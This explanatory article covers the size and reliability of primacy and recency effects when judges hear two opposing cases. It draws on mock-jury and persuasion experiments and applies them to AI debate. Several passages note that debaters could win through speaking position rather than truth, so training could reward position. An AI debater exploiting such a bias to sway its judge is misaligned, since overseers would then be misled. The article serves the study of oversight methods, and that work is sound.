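# How large and how reliable are order effects when people judge two opposing cases?

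## What is an order effect, and how is its size measured?

An order effect is a difference in the final judgment caused only by the order in which people receive the same material. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports one from an experiment in which 332 people acted as jurors in a short criminal case. A company accuses an employee of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, and an eyewitness is confident of having seen him there, but soon after the theft he was somewhere that was hard to reach in that time. The jurors received this evidence in different orders. Among those who also stated a provisional leaning halfway through, the conviction rate estimated with the study's model was 33% when the incriminating evidence came first and 58% when it came last.

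The side heard last gained, so this is a recency effect. A primacy effect favours the side heard first. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, found one in a mock trial, where guilty verdicts were more common when the witnesses who pointed to guilt testified early.

A perfectly consistent judge would show neither. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, write the requirement as an equation:

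P(guilt | evidence 1, evidence 2) = P(guilt | evidence 2, evidence 1)

Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, the order of independent pieces of evidence should not affect the final judgment. This is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. If a juror starts at 50%, and the prosecution's evidence adds 1.5 and the defence's subtracts 1.0, the juror ends at +0.5, or 62%, whichever side goes first. Order could matter if an advocate chose it, because the judge might learn something from the choice. Experimenters can rule this out by assigning the order at random.

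Legal systems differ on who speaks last in a trial. German law guarantees the defendant the last word. In United States federal courts, the prosecution gives the first closing argument, the defence responds, and the prosecution then replies.

The same choice arises in AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the verdicts can be used for training. The method assumes that true claims are easier to defend than false ones against an opponent who looks for flaws (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*). The debaters are meant to be equally capable, and are often two copies of one model, so a fairly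 small advantage from speaking position might decide the winner. Training would then reward debaters for their speaking position.

### The two-order experiment

In the basic experiment, two groups judge the same case but receive the two sides' evidence in opposite orders. For *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) wrote four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence for a criminal case, then randomly assigned 159 people to read one set or the other first. The order within each set stayed the same. Presenting the same material in both orders, to different judges or in different trials, is called counterbalancing.

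An order effect is the difference between how the prosecution does when it goes first and how it does when it goes last. Comparing the prosecution with the defence within a single order can't measure this, because one side may just have the better case. The two sides need not be equally strong, since the measure compares the same side in both positions.

The material must make sense in either order. In a first study, Engel and Glöckner's team used only two sequences, one with the incriminating evidence first and one that alternated between the sides. Before adding the full reversal, they had to adjust the case so that the facts still followed logically.

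Both orders must also be tested with the same response mode, which is the way a study collects judgments. The mode can be step-by-step, where the judge gives a rating after each piece of evidence, or end-of-sequence, where the judge gives one rating after hearing everything. If the two orders used different response modes, a difference in verdicts could come from either the order or the mode. The mode can matter, since Qiao and Lagnado found an order effect under step-by-step judgment but none when people judged each set of evidence as a whole.

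People remember a case after reading it in one order, so experiments on human judges usually compare groups that read it in different orders. An AI judge doesn't remember earlier conversations, so a researcher can give one model the same case in both orders, each time in a new conversation, and see whether its verdict on that case changes.

#### When the second speaker can answer

In a live argument, the second speaker can adapt her case to what the first speaker said. If she does, reversing the order of the speakers changes the content of the arguments as well as their order, so the experiment no longer isolates an order effect.

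In a 1962 mock-jury study by Insko, as Engel and colleagues summarise it, each side's statement either kept to its own case or also discussed and dismissed the evidence against it. When only one side addressed the opposing evidence, that side gained the advantage, whether it spoke first or last.

In each round of a sequential AI debate, the second debater sees the first one's argument before replying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having both debaters write simultaneously, seeing only the transcripts of earlier rounds. They then made a second version of each debate by swapping the arguments' positions on the page, which turned 100 debates into 200. The two versions of a debate differ only in those positions.

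People who design courtroom procedures or debate protocols may find it more useful to measure the combined advantage of speaking last and being able to reply. This differs from a pure order effect, and a remedy for one won't necessarily help with the other. For example, showing the judge the same transcript in both orders cancels a pure order effect on average, but it doesn't help a debater who never got the chance to respond.

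#### Reversal within a case and across cases

Counterbalancing can also fail if the cases shown in one order are stronger than those shown in the other. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by reversing the order within each case. It used six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part. A case with weak evidence against the defendant is weak in both orders, so its weakness doesn't affect the comparison.

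In Liu and colleagues' debates about four detective stories, the side that accused the real culprit always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two. Judges picked the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among judges who explained their choice in writing, accuracy ranged from 72% in the easiest story to 29% in the hardest. If the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were easier, that alone could produce much of the gap. Although the study had 369 participants, its test of speaking order compares two stories with two others, so more participants would not have separated the effect of order from differences between the stories.

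Judging each case in both orders also shows changes that an average can hide, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), AI agents with opposing starting positions debated whether a text was relevant to a search query. Swapping which agent went first changed the label in 22 of 676 cases. Eight went from relevant to irrelevant and 14 went the other way. So 3.3% of the labels flipped, but the overall share of "relevant" labels moved by less than one percentage point. Some of the flips may have nothing to do with order, because AI models can give different answers to an identical question. Running the same order twice would show how often this happens.

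Two other effects have similar names but don't involve a contest between two sides of one case. Bessis and colleagues distinguish the effect of evidence order from the tendency of some AI models to pick, for example, the first option in a multiple-choice list regardless of its content. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, studied how a person's decision in one whole case influences their decision in the next.

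### Measures of size

The simplest measure is the order shift, the percentage-point difference in one side's support between speaking first and speaking last. If a side wins 40% of the time in one position and 60% in the other, the shift is 20 points. Compared with an even contest, the better position adds only half of that, raising the side from 50% to 60%. Some papers report the full shift and others report half. Liu and colleagues, who measured the effect of rhetorical tricks, report 8.6 points, which is half the difference between using the tricks to help one side and using them to help the other. The full difference in their model is about 17 points.

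An odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages. Winning 60% of the time means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and winning 40% of the time means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Dividing the second by the first gives the reciprocal, 0.44, which describes the same effect. An odds ratio of 1 means there is no effect.

The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, which is the difference in log-odds. The log-odds scale is useful because a side's strength and its position can be separate terms in a sum. If s is the strength of a side's case and b is the benefit of the better position, the side's log-odds of winning are s + b in the better position and s − b in the worse one. The difference is 2b, and the average is s. With win rates of 60% and 40%, s is zero and b is 0.405.

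In the theft case, the log-odds of 33% and 58% average about −0.21, which corresponds to a conviction rate of 45%. The authors' model gives the same rate for jurors who read incriminating and exculpating evidence in alternation, which is a small check on this arithmetic.

Many papers give only regression coefficients, which in a logistic regression are already in log-odds. For jurors who stated no provisional leaning, Engel and colleagues report a baseline of −0.932 when the incriminating evidence came first and an increase of 1.132 when it came last. These figures correspond to conviction rates of 28% with the incriminating evidence first and 55% with it last.

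Psychologists who collect ratings usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of ratings among individuals). Troop and Lagnado treat 0.40 as a medium effect. Multiplying log-odds by √3/π, or about 0.55, gives an approximate d, so 0.81 becomes 0.45.

| Example | Worse position | Better position | Order shift | Odds ratio | Log-odds difference | Approximate d |
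|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| One-sided contest | 86% | 93% | 7 points | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Theft case, Engel and colleagues | 33% | 58% | 25 points | 2.8 | 1.03 | 0.57 |

The conversion from an odds ratio to d is rough. Troop and Lagnado asked people about two legal applications and compared the answers of those who saw one application first with the answers of those who saw the other first. (This is a difference between two applications, not an order effect, but the arithmetic is the same.) The gap was 0.75 standard deviations on a scale of acceptability. On the yes-or-no question of whether to grant the application, the odds ratio was 6.21, which converts to a d of about 1.0, a larger effect from the same people.

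### Why ratings and verdicts can disagree

Order often changes the ratings without changing the verdicts. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 407 law students a murder case. The students rated the suspect's guilt as more likely when the incriminating evidence came late, but conviction rates did not depend on the order.

An order effect changes a juror's verdict only if it moves her estimate of the probability of guilt across her threshold for convicting. If she convicts only above 90%, a shift from 88% to 92% changes her verdict, but a larger shift from 60% to 70% does not. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment by McKenzie and others in which the average rating went from 0.72 to 0.75 when the order changed. Whether a shift of that size matters depends almost entirely on how many jurors are close to their threshold.

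The same shift in ratings can change the conviction rate by different amounts, depending on how close the average rating is to the threshold for convicting. Suppose individual ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and order moves every rating by 5 points. If the average across the two orders is at the threshold, convictions go from 45% to 55%. If it is 40 points below, they go from about 1.7% to 3%. In the theft case, moving the incriminating evidence to the end raised the average rating of guilt by 11 points, from 53% to 64%, and raised convictions by 25 points.

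Some of the disagreements may arise because a yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a rating between 0 and 100, so an experiment of a given size estimates the effect on verdicts less precisely. In their first study, with 221 participants, Engel and colleagues found a significant difference in ratings (p = 0.01) but not in verdicts (p = 0.21). Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* quotes the conviction rates from the published version as 32% with the incriminating evidence first and 40% with alternating evidence. The sample was too small to show whether this eight-point difference was a real effect or chance.

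In AI debate, the verdict is usually what matters. A given advantage in log-odds changes the most verdicts when the debaters are closely matched, so that each would win about half the time if order had no influence, as the first two rows of the table show. But a 50% win rate can occur when all the judges are undecided, or when half of them firmly favor each side. Order could sway most of the undecided judges but hardly any of the firm ones.

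## What have experiments with two opposing messages found?

In an early and influential experiment in 1925, the psychologist Frederick Lund gave college students a written argument for one side of a controversial question, then one for the other. The argument they read first influenced their opinions more, whichever side it took. Lund proposed this as a general "law of primacy in persuasion". According to *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* (Lawson, 1968), the law holds that the side presented first changes opinion more when all other factors are equal.

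Lund thought pride was part of the reason. In a 1930 book quoted in Mitchell's *Why Should The Prosecutor Get The Last Word?* (2000), he argued that people tend to form an opinion the first time they meet a proposition. He added that they may become emotionally attached to that opinion if someone later contradicts it, because they don't want their ideas to look weak.

Psychologists generally accepted the law until 1950, when Cromwell reported a recency effect.

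### The attempt to repeat Lund's result

In 1953 Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley reviewed the evidence on order and concluded that neither primacy nor recency appeared consistently. According to Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, they thought the results might differ partly because some teachers presented the arguments to their own students, who might, for example, study the first argument as part of the course.

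Hovland and Mandell then repeated Lund's test for *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*, a collection that Hovland and his colleagues published in 1957. They counterbalanced the order of the two arguments and had everyone fill in an opinion questionnaire after each one.

With questionnaires at both points, a researcher can compare either how far each message moved people or the two groups' final opinions. The two methods give the same answer if both groups start from the same average. Suppose average support for a proposal starts at 50 on a 100-point scale in both groups. In the group that hears the case in favour first, support rises to 70 and then falls to 55. In the other group, it falls to 35 and then rises to 50. The messages heard first moved opinion by a total of 35 points (20 and 15), and the messages heard second moved it by 30 (15 and 15). The difference of five points would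 be a primacy effect, and it equals the gap between the final ratings of 55 and 50.

Hovland and Mandell found a primacy effect in some groups but a recency effect in most. That is good evidence against a universal law of primacy, but much weaker evidence for a law of recency. A count of groups doesn't show how large the effects were, and even if order had no influence, each group would lean one way or the other by chance. With four groups, for example, three or more would lean towards recency about 31% of the time.

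Hovland and Mandell offered two possible reasons why their result differed from Lund's. Lund's students may have been more motivated to learn the first argument. They may also have felt committed to the opinion they stated after reading it.

Another experiment in the 1957 book tested the effect of publicly committing to an opinion. The researchers presented one side of an issue without telling participants that they would hear the other side later. Half of the participants then wrote down their opinions for publication, and the other half wrote them anonymously. The opposing argument, which everyone then received, changed the opinions of the public group less. Cohen reports that the researchers thought people who had put their views on record wanted to seem consistent and honest to those they expected to deal with.

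Cohen's comparison of public and anonymous groups shows that public commitment weakens the effect of the second message. Cohen calls this a primacy effect, but a smaller recency effect would produce the same difference between the groups. To show that the side heard first has the advantage, an experiment must also compare the two orders.

Stating an opinion privately seems to matter less. In Hovland and Mandell's study, answering anonymous questionnaires didn't preserve the first side's advantage. In Engel and colleagues' theft case, the side heard last gained about as much whether or not jurors indicated halfway through which way they were leaning.

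Experiments have given less support to the explanation based on learning. If people are persuaded by whichever argument they learned better, their memory of the arguments should predict their opinions. But according to Smith's encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, memory did not strongly predict persuasion. Mitchell cites an experiment by Wilson and Miller in which learning accounted for only a modest part of the variation in opinions.

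### One message with two sides, or two speakers

Some of the best-known primacy effects come from experiments in which a single source gives conflicting information. For the 1957 book, Abraham Luchins wrote two passages about a stranger, one describing an introvert and the other an extrovert. Participants read both passages, in one order or the other, as a description of the same person. They then chose adjectives for him, wrote a short account of his personality and predicted how he would behave. The passage they read first influenced their answers considerably more than the second.

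Luchins reversed this effect in three ways. When he warned people beforehand that first impressions can be wrong, the second passage had more influence than the first (a recency effect). A warning between the two passages produced a weaker recency effect, and arithmetic exercises between the passages produced the weakest.

An even simpler experiment uses a list of adjectives. In Mitchell's example, people form a favourable impression of someone described as "intelligent, kind, reflective, stingy, angry", and an unfavourable one if they hear the same words in reverse. Psychologists have proposed several explanations:

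- The first words change the meaning of the later ones. After "intelligent", "angry" may suggest impatience with incompetence.
- People give less weight to later words that conflict with the first ones.
- People pay less attention as the list goes on.
- People quickly form a theory of what the person is like, and don't revise it enough.

Another explanation is that someone describing an acquaintance usually begins with what seems most important, so a listener may reasonably give the first words more weight. Mitchell notes that Hogarth and Einhorn, who developed a theory of how people update their beliefs, recognised this possibility.

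This explanation wouldn't apply to two opposing speakers if a rule or a coin toss decides who begins, but the others could. A juror might form a theory of the case during the prosecution's speech and interpret the defence's speech in light of it. So a primacy effect in a single description is some reason to expect one between two speakers, but it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

Advocates also have to decide how to order the arguments within their own speeches. Hovland, Janis and Kelley suggested starting with the strongest arguments if the audience has little interest, to catch its attention, and building up to them if the audience is already attentive and motivated to learn. In a debate, each side can make this choice whether it speaks first or last. Reversing the speakers without changing their speeches keeps the order within each speech the same.

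A single speaker can also discuss the opposing case while arguing against it. Lumsdaine and Janis studied this in 1953, using messages arguing that Russia would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. Some people heard only the supporting arguments, and others also heard opposing ones. A week later, half of each group heard a counterargument, and the people who had originally heard both sides resisted it more. The two kinds of message did not differ in effect among people who heard no counterargument.

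The first speaker in a debate might therefore reduce the second speaker's influence by addressing the opposing case early. Like the second speaker's chance to reply, this advantage comes from what the speaker says, so it is not a pure order effect.

### The search for conditions

After 1957, researchers mostly stopped asking whether primacy was a general law and looked for conditions that would favour the first message or the second. Miller and Campbell (1959) studied the delay between the messages. Others studied whether order effects depended on how familiar the topic was, whether people knew they would hear a second side, and how interested they were.

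Later writers disagree about how familiarity with a topic affects primacy. Rieke and Stutman, quoted by Mitchell, cite a 1961 experiment by Robert Lana as evidence of a primacy effect when the topic is unfamiliar. They reason that jurors at the start of a trial need a way to organise the information, and that the first arguments supply it. By closing arguments, the jurors know the case, so Rieke and Stutman expect the most recent arguments to have the advantage. Other summaries of the same literature link primacy to highly familiar topics.

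People who know that another side will follow might hold back their judgment, which should weaken primacy. The commitment experiment is consistent with this idea, since its participants did not expect a second message, but it didn't test the idea directly because it had no group that did. Luchins warned people that first impressions are unreliable, which is different from telling them that an opponent is about to speak. The judge in a trial or debate knows from the start that both sides will be heard, so a primacy effect that depends on surprise would be unlikely to appear there.

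By 1966 the list of possible influences was long. In *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency*, Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966) wrote that attempts to fit several of these influences into one theory had not been completely successful. They proposed ranking the variables by how strongly each could produce primacy or recency. Such a ranking would help when two conditions have opposite effects, for example when an audience has publicly committed itself after the first speech but has also been warned about first impressions.

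A ranking is useful only if researchers can work it out before they see the result. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations. If nobody has measured how strong each condition is, researchers can attribute almost any result to whichever condition would shift judgments in that direction.

In an experiment on opinion change, Norman Anderson (1959) found recency effects that faded as people read more arguments, leaving a primacy effect. He suggested that an opinion has a superficial part, which follows the latest argument, and a "basal" part, which forms more slowly and then resists change. This can explain why the same person might show both effects, but Anderson called it somewhat speculative, and he added it to account for results that his original model hadn't predicted.

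Lawson, writing for lawyers in 1968, reported that recent experiments had found primacy only under certain conditions. But he also asked why the first of two equally persuasive messages is more effective "under most conditions", which is close to Lund's original claim. The experiments in the 1957 book don't support the phrase "most conditions". According to Smith, many found primacy, others found recency and some found neither.

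Lawyers went on repeating stronger claims, including the popular one that 80% of jurors make up their minds by the end of the opening statements. Bettyruth Walter, a sociologist who observed closing arguments in 66 trials and interviewed 223 jurors, could not find the study behind this figure. Mitchell adds that researchers couldn't have obtained it from real trials, because nobody may stop a trial to ask jurors which side they favour.

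Research on persuasion slowed after the 1960s. A trial-practice book by Aron, Fast and Klein, which Mitchell quotes, attributes the slowdown to the growing number of inconsistent results and the unexpected complications that each new study revealed.

### Motivation to think

Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, proposed that much of the inconsistency came from how hard people thought about the messages, which psychologists call elaboration. More elaboration should produce primacy, because a person who examines the first argument closely may form a firm opinion and then look for faults in the second. Less elaboration should produce recency, because someone who gives both arguments little thought may be influenced by the most recent one.

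Two experiments with opposing messages tested whether order effects depend on elaboration, which is how much people think about the messages. Each experiment varied the order of the messages and how personally relevant the topic was to the participants, since relevance should give people more reason to think about it. As predicted, the first message had more influence when elaboration was high (a primacy effect), and the second had more influence when it was low (a recency effect).

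If this is right, an experiment could find no overall order effect even though order influenced nearly everyone. Suppose that speaking first adds 10 points to a side's support among people who think hard and subtracts 10 among those who don't. In an audience split evenly between the two groups, the average shift would be zero. A null result from a mixed audience would then be a poor guide to how order affects a panel of judges who all think carefully.

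A difference between two order shifts is harder to measure than one overall shift. If 200 people give yes-or-no verdicts and about half vote each way, the standard error of the overall order shift (the typical size of its chance error) is about 7 points. If they are split into two groups of 100, the standard error of the difference between the groups' shifts is about 14 points. A complete reversal from 10 points of primacy to 10 points of recency makes a difference of 20 points, which compensates for the larger error. If careful thought only removes a 10-point recency effect, the difference is 10 points, and chance could easily hide it.

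Other research suggests that careful thought reduces order effects without reversing them. Krugman (1965) quotes Hovland's 1957 conclusion that order matters more for people with "relatively weak desires for understanding" than for those with high "cognitive needs". Smith reports that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that both primacy and recency tended to diminish when people felt responsible for a decision or thought its outcome was important. Mitchell describes an experiment in which order effects disappeared when people were told they would have to justify their decisions.

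Smith presents Tetlock's findings as consistent with the research on persuasion, but the two lead to different predictions for a conscientious judge. Haugtvedt and Wegener's theory predicts an advantage for the side heard first, while Tetlock's findings imply that the order should matter little.

#### Chunking

Petty, Tormala, Hawkins and Wegener proposed in 2001 that the effect of motivation depends on whether the arguments are "chunked", meaning presented in separate, clearly labelled blocks, such as all the arguments in favour followed by all the arguments against. Arguments presented without such blocks are "unchunked".

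In two studies, participants read arguments for and against a hypothetical exam policy. The researchers varied the order of the arguments and whether they were chunked. One study looked at motivation through the policy's personal relevance. The other used need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The results were as follows:

| Format of the arguments | People highly motivated to think | People less motivated to think |
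|---|---|---|
| Chunked | More susceptible to primacy | Less susceptible to primacy |
| Unchunked | Less susceptible to primacy | More susceptible to primacy |

The comparisons are between the two kinds of people, so those described as "less susceptible to primacy" could have shown a small primacy effect, none, or a recency effect.

A possible explanation is that a labelled block gives careful readers a natural point to form an opinion. Without one, they may keep an open mind until they have read everything. Less motivated readers may form an impression from the first few ungrouped arguments and then lose interest. Because experiments present their material differently, this might explain some of the disagreement about whether careful thought strengthens or weakens primacy.

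Opposing speeches are usually chunked, because the judge knows who is speaking and which side they are on. The theory therefore predicts primacy among careful judges who hear one complete speech from each side. A debate with many short turns would be less chunked, so the prediction would be less clear.

Some later results don't easily fit the theory. Engel and colleagues' jurors read the incriminating and exculpating evidence in separate blocks, and their judgments shifted toward the side they read last. Perhaps those jurors weren't thinking very hard, or the blocks weren't labelled clearly enough. But unless an experiment measures or varies these things separately, such explanations can reconcile the theory with almost any result.

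#### Were the predictions confirmed independently?

Haugtvedt and Wegener developed their explanation from a review of earlier research and then tested it in new experiments. The chunking studies also tested a stated hypothesis. This makes both explanations stronger than ones invented to fit existing results. But Wegener co-wrote both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

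Other teams have studied parts of the theory. Four years before Haugtvedt and Wegener's paper, Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) studied need for cognition and presentation order in how jurors are persuaded, in *Juror interpretations of ambiguous evidence*. Pang and Qiu (2016), in *Effect of Online Review Chunking on Product Attitude*, ran two shopping experiments on chunking and motivation to think. They tested how grouping positive and negative reviews affected people's attitudes to a product, but not whether the reviews read first had more influence than those read last.

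A direct test of the chunking theory would have to vary order, grouping and motivation in the same experiment, which requires eight groups and many participants. With 200 participants, each group would have only 25 people. If they gave yes-or-no verdicts near 50%, the standard error of the comparison that tests the theory would be about 28 percentage points.

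## How does delay change which side gains?

Delay is easier to study than motivation because researchers can set it exactly. They can present the second side's case straight after the first or a week later, and ask for a verdict at once or after a further wait. Miller and Campbell varied both delays in their 1959 experiment.

They started with the transcript of a real trial, in which a plaintiff sought damages over a defective vaporizer. A trial normally mixes the two sides, since each lawyer questions the other's witnesses. As LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes, Miller and Campbell edited the transcript so that everything supporting the plaintiff formed one long block and everything supporting the other side formed another. They could then swap the blocks or put a week between them. They used four timings:

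- both messages together, with the judgment straight afterwards
- both messages together, with the judgment a week later
- the messages a week apart, with the judgment straight after the second
- the messages a week apart, with the judgment another week later

### Two forgetting curves

Miller and Campbell based their predictions on how people forget. Memory for new material usually fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If a message loses influence as people forget it, a gap between the messages should help the second speaker, because the first message has had longer to fade. A wait before the judgment should reduce this advantage, because people forget the second message faster than the first during that time.

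Suppose a message shifts opinion towards its side by 10 points at first, by 6 points after one week and by 5 after two. If the messages are a week apart and people judge right after the second, the last speaker's effect is 10 points and the first speaker's is 6, so the last speaker has a 4-point advantage. If people wait another week to judge, the effects are 6 and 5, and the advantage shrinks to 1 point. If there is no gap between the messages, their effects fade equally and neither side gains.

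If both messages lose influence along the same curve, a primacy effect can't occur, because the earlier message is always at least as old as the later one and so can't have more influence. Delay can reduce the last speaker's advantage to almost nothing, but it can't give the advantage to the first speaker.

A reversal requires the earlier message to fade more slowly than the later one. Interference could cause this, because someone who has just learned one account of a dispute may find it harder to retain a second account of the same events. Lund's law of primacy would also justify assuming this, but primacy would then be built into the theory, so a primacy effect would be unsurprising.

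Suppose the earlier message keeps 70% of its pull each week and the later one keeps 50%. If the messages are g weeks apart and people judge d weeks after the second, the last speaker's advantage in points is:

10 × (0.5^d − 0.7^(g+d))

| Timing | Pull of earlier message | Pull of later message | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, judgment at once | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Together, judgment a week later | 7 | 5 | First speaker, by 2 |
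| A week apart, judgment at once | 7 | 10 | Last speaker, by 3 |
| A week apart, judgment a week later | 4.9 | 5 | Last speaker, by 0.1 |

The numbers are invented, but much of the pattern doesn't depend on them. If each message loses a fixed share of its pull every week, and the earlier one loses the smaller share, five comparisons always come out the same way. The last speaker does better with:

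- a gap and an immediate judgment than with no gap and an immediate judgment
- a gap and an immediate judgment than with a gap and a delayed judgment
- a gap and an immediate judgment than with no gap and a delayed judgment
- no gap and an immediate judgment than with no gap and a delayed judgment
- a gap and a delayed judgment than with no gap and a delayed judgment

The theory makes no firm prediction about how a week's delay in both places compares with no delay. If the earlier message kept 80% of its influence each week, the first speaker would gain 1.4 points in the bottom row of the table, but if it kept 60%, the last speaker would gain 1.4 points.

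### The results

LibreTexts reports the outcome for three of the timings. When people received the two messages back to back and judged immediately, order made no difference. When they judged a week later instead, the side presented first did better. When the messages were a week apart and people judged right after the second, the side presented last did better.

These outcomes bear on three of the five predictions. The best supported is that the last speaker does better with a gap and an immediate judgment than with no gap and a delayed judgment, since the two timings produced effects in opposite directions. The evidence for the other two is weaker because each compares a timing that showed an effect with one that showed none. Suppose the order shift is 12 points with one timing and 6 with another, each with a standard error of 5. Only the 12-point shift is statistically significant, but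 the difference between them is 6 points with a standard error of about 7, which could easily be due to chance.

The textbook gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so a week's delay might have moved opinion by a few points or by many.

Based on the experiment, LibreTexts recommends speaking first if the opponent will follow immediately and the decision will come later, and speaking last if there is a gap between the speeches and the decision will follow the second one. Some lawyers expect the reverse. Mitchell reasons in *Why Should The Prosecutor Get The Last Word?* that primacy should be strongest when a long time passes between the first message and the reply. But the trial-practice book he cites in support says that first impressions weaken with time, which fits Miller and Campbell's result better than his expectation.

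Two follow-up experiments extended the design. Miller and Campbell had used only two delays, none and a week, which can test the direction of an effect but not the shape of a forgetting curve. Insko used several intervals in 1964, which allows a test of the theory's more specific prediction that each extra week between the messages should help the last speaker less than the previous week did. At the rates in the table, if people judge immediately after the last message, the last speaker gains 3 points from a one-week gap, 5.1 from two weeks and 6.6 from three.

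Wilson and Miller added repetition in 1968. If forgetting causes the recency effect, people who hear the earlier message repeated should remember more of it when the opposing message arrives, so the last speaker should gain less.

### Does memory explain the effect?

Miller and Campbell's recency effect fits the forgetting theory. LibreTexts reports that when a week separated the messages, people remembered much more about the side they had received last.

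The primacy effect is harder to explain. According to the theory, people who received both messages together should remember the first side better a week later. LibreTexts uses memory to explain the recency effect but gives no cause for the primacy effect.

Even for recency, better memory for the last side doesn't prove that memory changed people's opinions. Suppose after a week's gap people recall eight arguments from the last speaker and four from the first, and on average favour the last speaker. If memory is the cause, those who recall ten of the last speaker's arguments should usually favour that side more than those who recall six. If they don't, the delay may have affected memory and opinion separately. *Primacy/Recency Effects* notes that the link between memory and persuasion is generally weak.

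One reason may be that people form an opinion while they listen and later remember the opinion better than the arguments. Psychologists call this on-line processing. A juror might decide on Monday that the plaintiff has a good case, forget most of the details by the following Monday, and still favour the plaintiff when the defendant's evidence begins. Anyone who judged by her memory of the details would then overestimate how much influence the plaintiff's case had lost.

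An early impression can also change how people interpret what comes next. *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors’ Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* describes an experiment in which some mock jurors read both negative and positive news stories before a trial, either alternating or in separate blocks. While they were reading, their view of which side was ahead tended to follow the most recent stories. But their verdicts showed a primacy effect, as did a measure of how far they distorted new information to fit the side they already favoured.

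This resembles Miller and Campbell's pattern of recency at first and primacy later, but it could occur even if people didn't remember the earlier stories better. The stories they read first could have influenced how they interpreted the others. However, the change from recency to primacy might come from the difference in questions instead of the delay, because saying who is ahead is not the same as giving a verdict.

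#### Working memory

Research on how people learn about causes suggests another reason why long delays might favour recency. In these experiments, people see a series of cases and judge whether one thing causes another. In some, the relation changes partway through, so the early and later cases point to different answers. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (2025) notes that all earlier research on order effects in this kind of judgment used short timeframes, and hypothesises that learning over a long period would shift judgments towards recency.

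Under this hypothesis, primacy and recency come from two different mental systems. Working memory, which holds a small amount of information for immediate use, lets a person form a strong theory early and keep it, which produces primacy. Reinforcement learning adjusts expectations a little after each outcome, so the latest outcomes count for more, which produces recency. If working memory is overloaded, reinforcement learning takes over.

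Two findings from short experiments support this account. People with better working memory show stronger primacy effects, although the correlation is weak, and adding to people's working memory load makes recency more common. It seems plausible that days or weeks of learning would have a similar effect, since nobody can keep a theory continuously in mind for that long.

It is less clear how well this account applies to opposing speeches, because a causal-learning task has no advocates and presents its evidence as many small observations instead of two organised cases. If it does apply, a difficult transcript could produce recency without any delay by overloading the reader's working memory.

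### Days and weeks between political messages

Most of the later evidence on long gaps comes from research on framing in political news. A news frame emphasises some aspects of an issue over others. One article might treat antibiotic resistance as an economic problem, and another as a public-health problem. Two frames that push opinion in different directions are somewhat like two opposing speeches, although neither article has to answer the other.

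A delay helps the later message more if the earlier one wears off quickly, but findings on how quickly that happens vary widely. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), in *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, cite one experiment in which a single frame still had an effect after three weeks, another in which the effect had gone after ten days, and a third in which it had weakened after two weeks. An opponent who speaks ten days after the first message may therefore face almost no competition from it, or may still have to overcome its effect.

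In *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*, Lecheler, Keer and colleagues tested whether repeating a news frame makes its effect last longer, using 296 participants. One group saw the same frame four times, at the start and after one day, one week and two weeks. A control group saw it once. According to a summary in Communication Currents, the single article still influenced opinions after two weeks, though less than repeated exposure did. After six weeks its effect had disappeared, while the repeated frame still had a detectable effect.

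Timing may explain part of that difference. At six weeks, the repeated group had last seen the frame four weeks earlier, but the control group had not seen it for six. Isolating the benefit of repetition would require the control group to read its only article at the two-week point. A sample of 296 could also be too small to detect a weak effect that remained after six weeks.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people prone to on-line processing changed their opinions much less, according to Lecheler and de Vreese's account of an earlier version of the work, which tested people again after three weeks.

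That exception could matter for judges in a trial or debate. Judges who know they must give a verdict have a reason to evaluate each argument as they hear it, while people reading the news usually don't. If judges are more like Chong and Druckman's on-line processors, a gap of a week may give the last speaker less of an advantage with them than with newspaper readers.

Two larger experiments also found recency effects. Lecheler and de Vreese had 1,324 participants, measured opinions immediately and at four later points, and showed some people a competing frame after the original one. The most recent frame had the strongest influence. People who knew more about politics were less prone to this effect and more likely to show a cumulative effect when the same frame was repeated.

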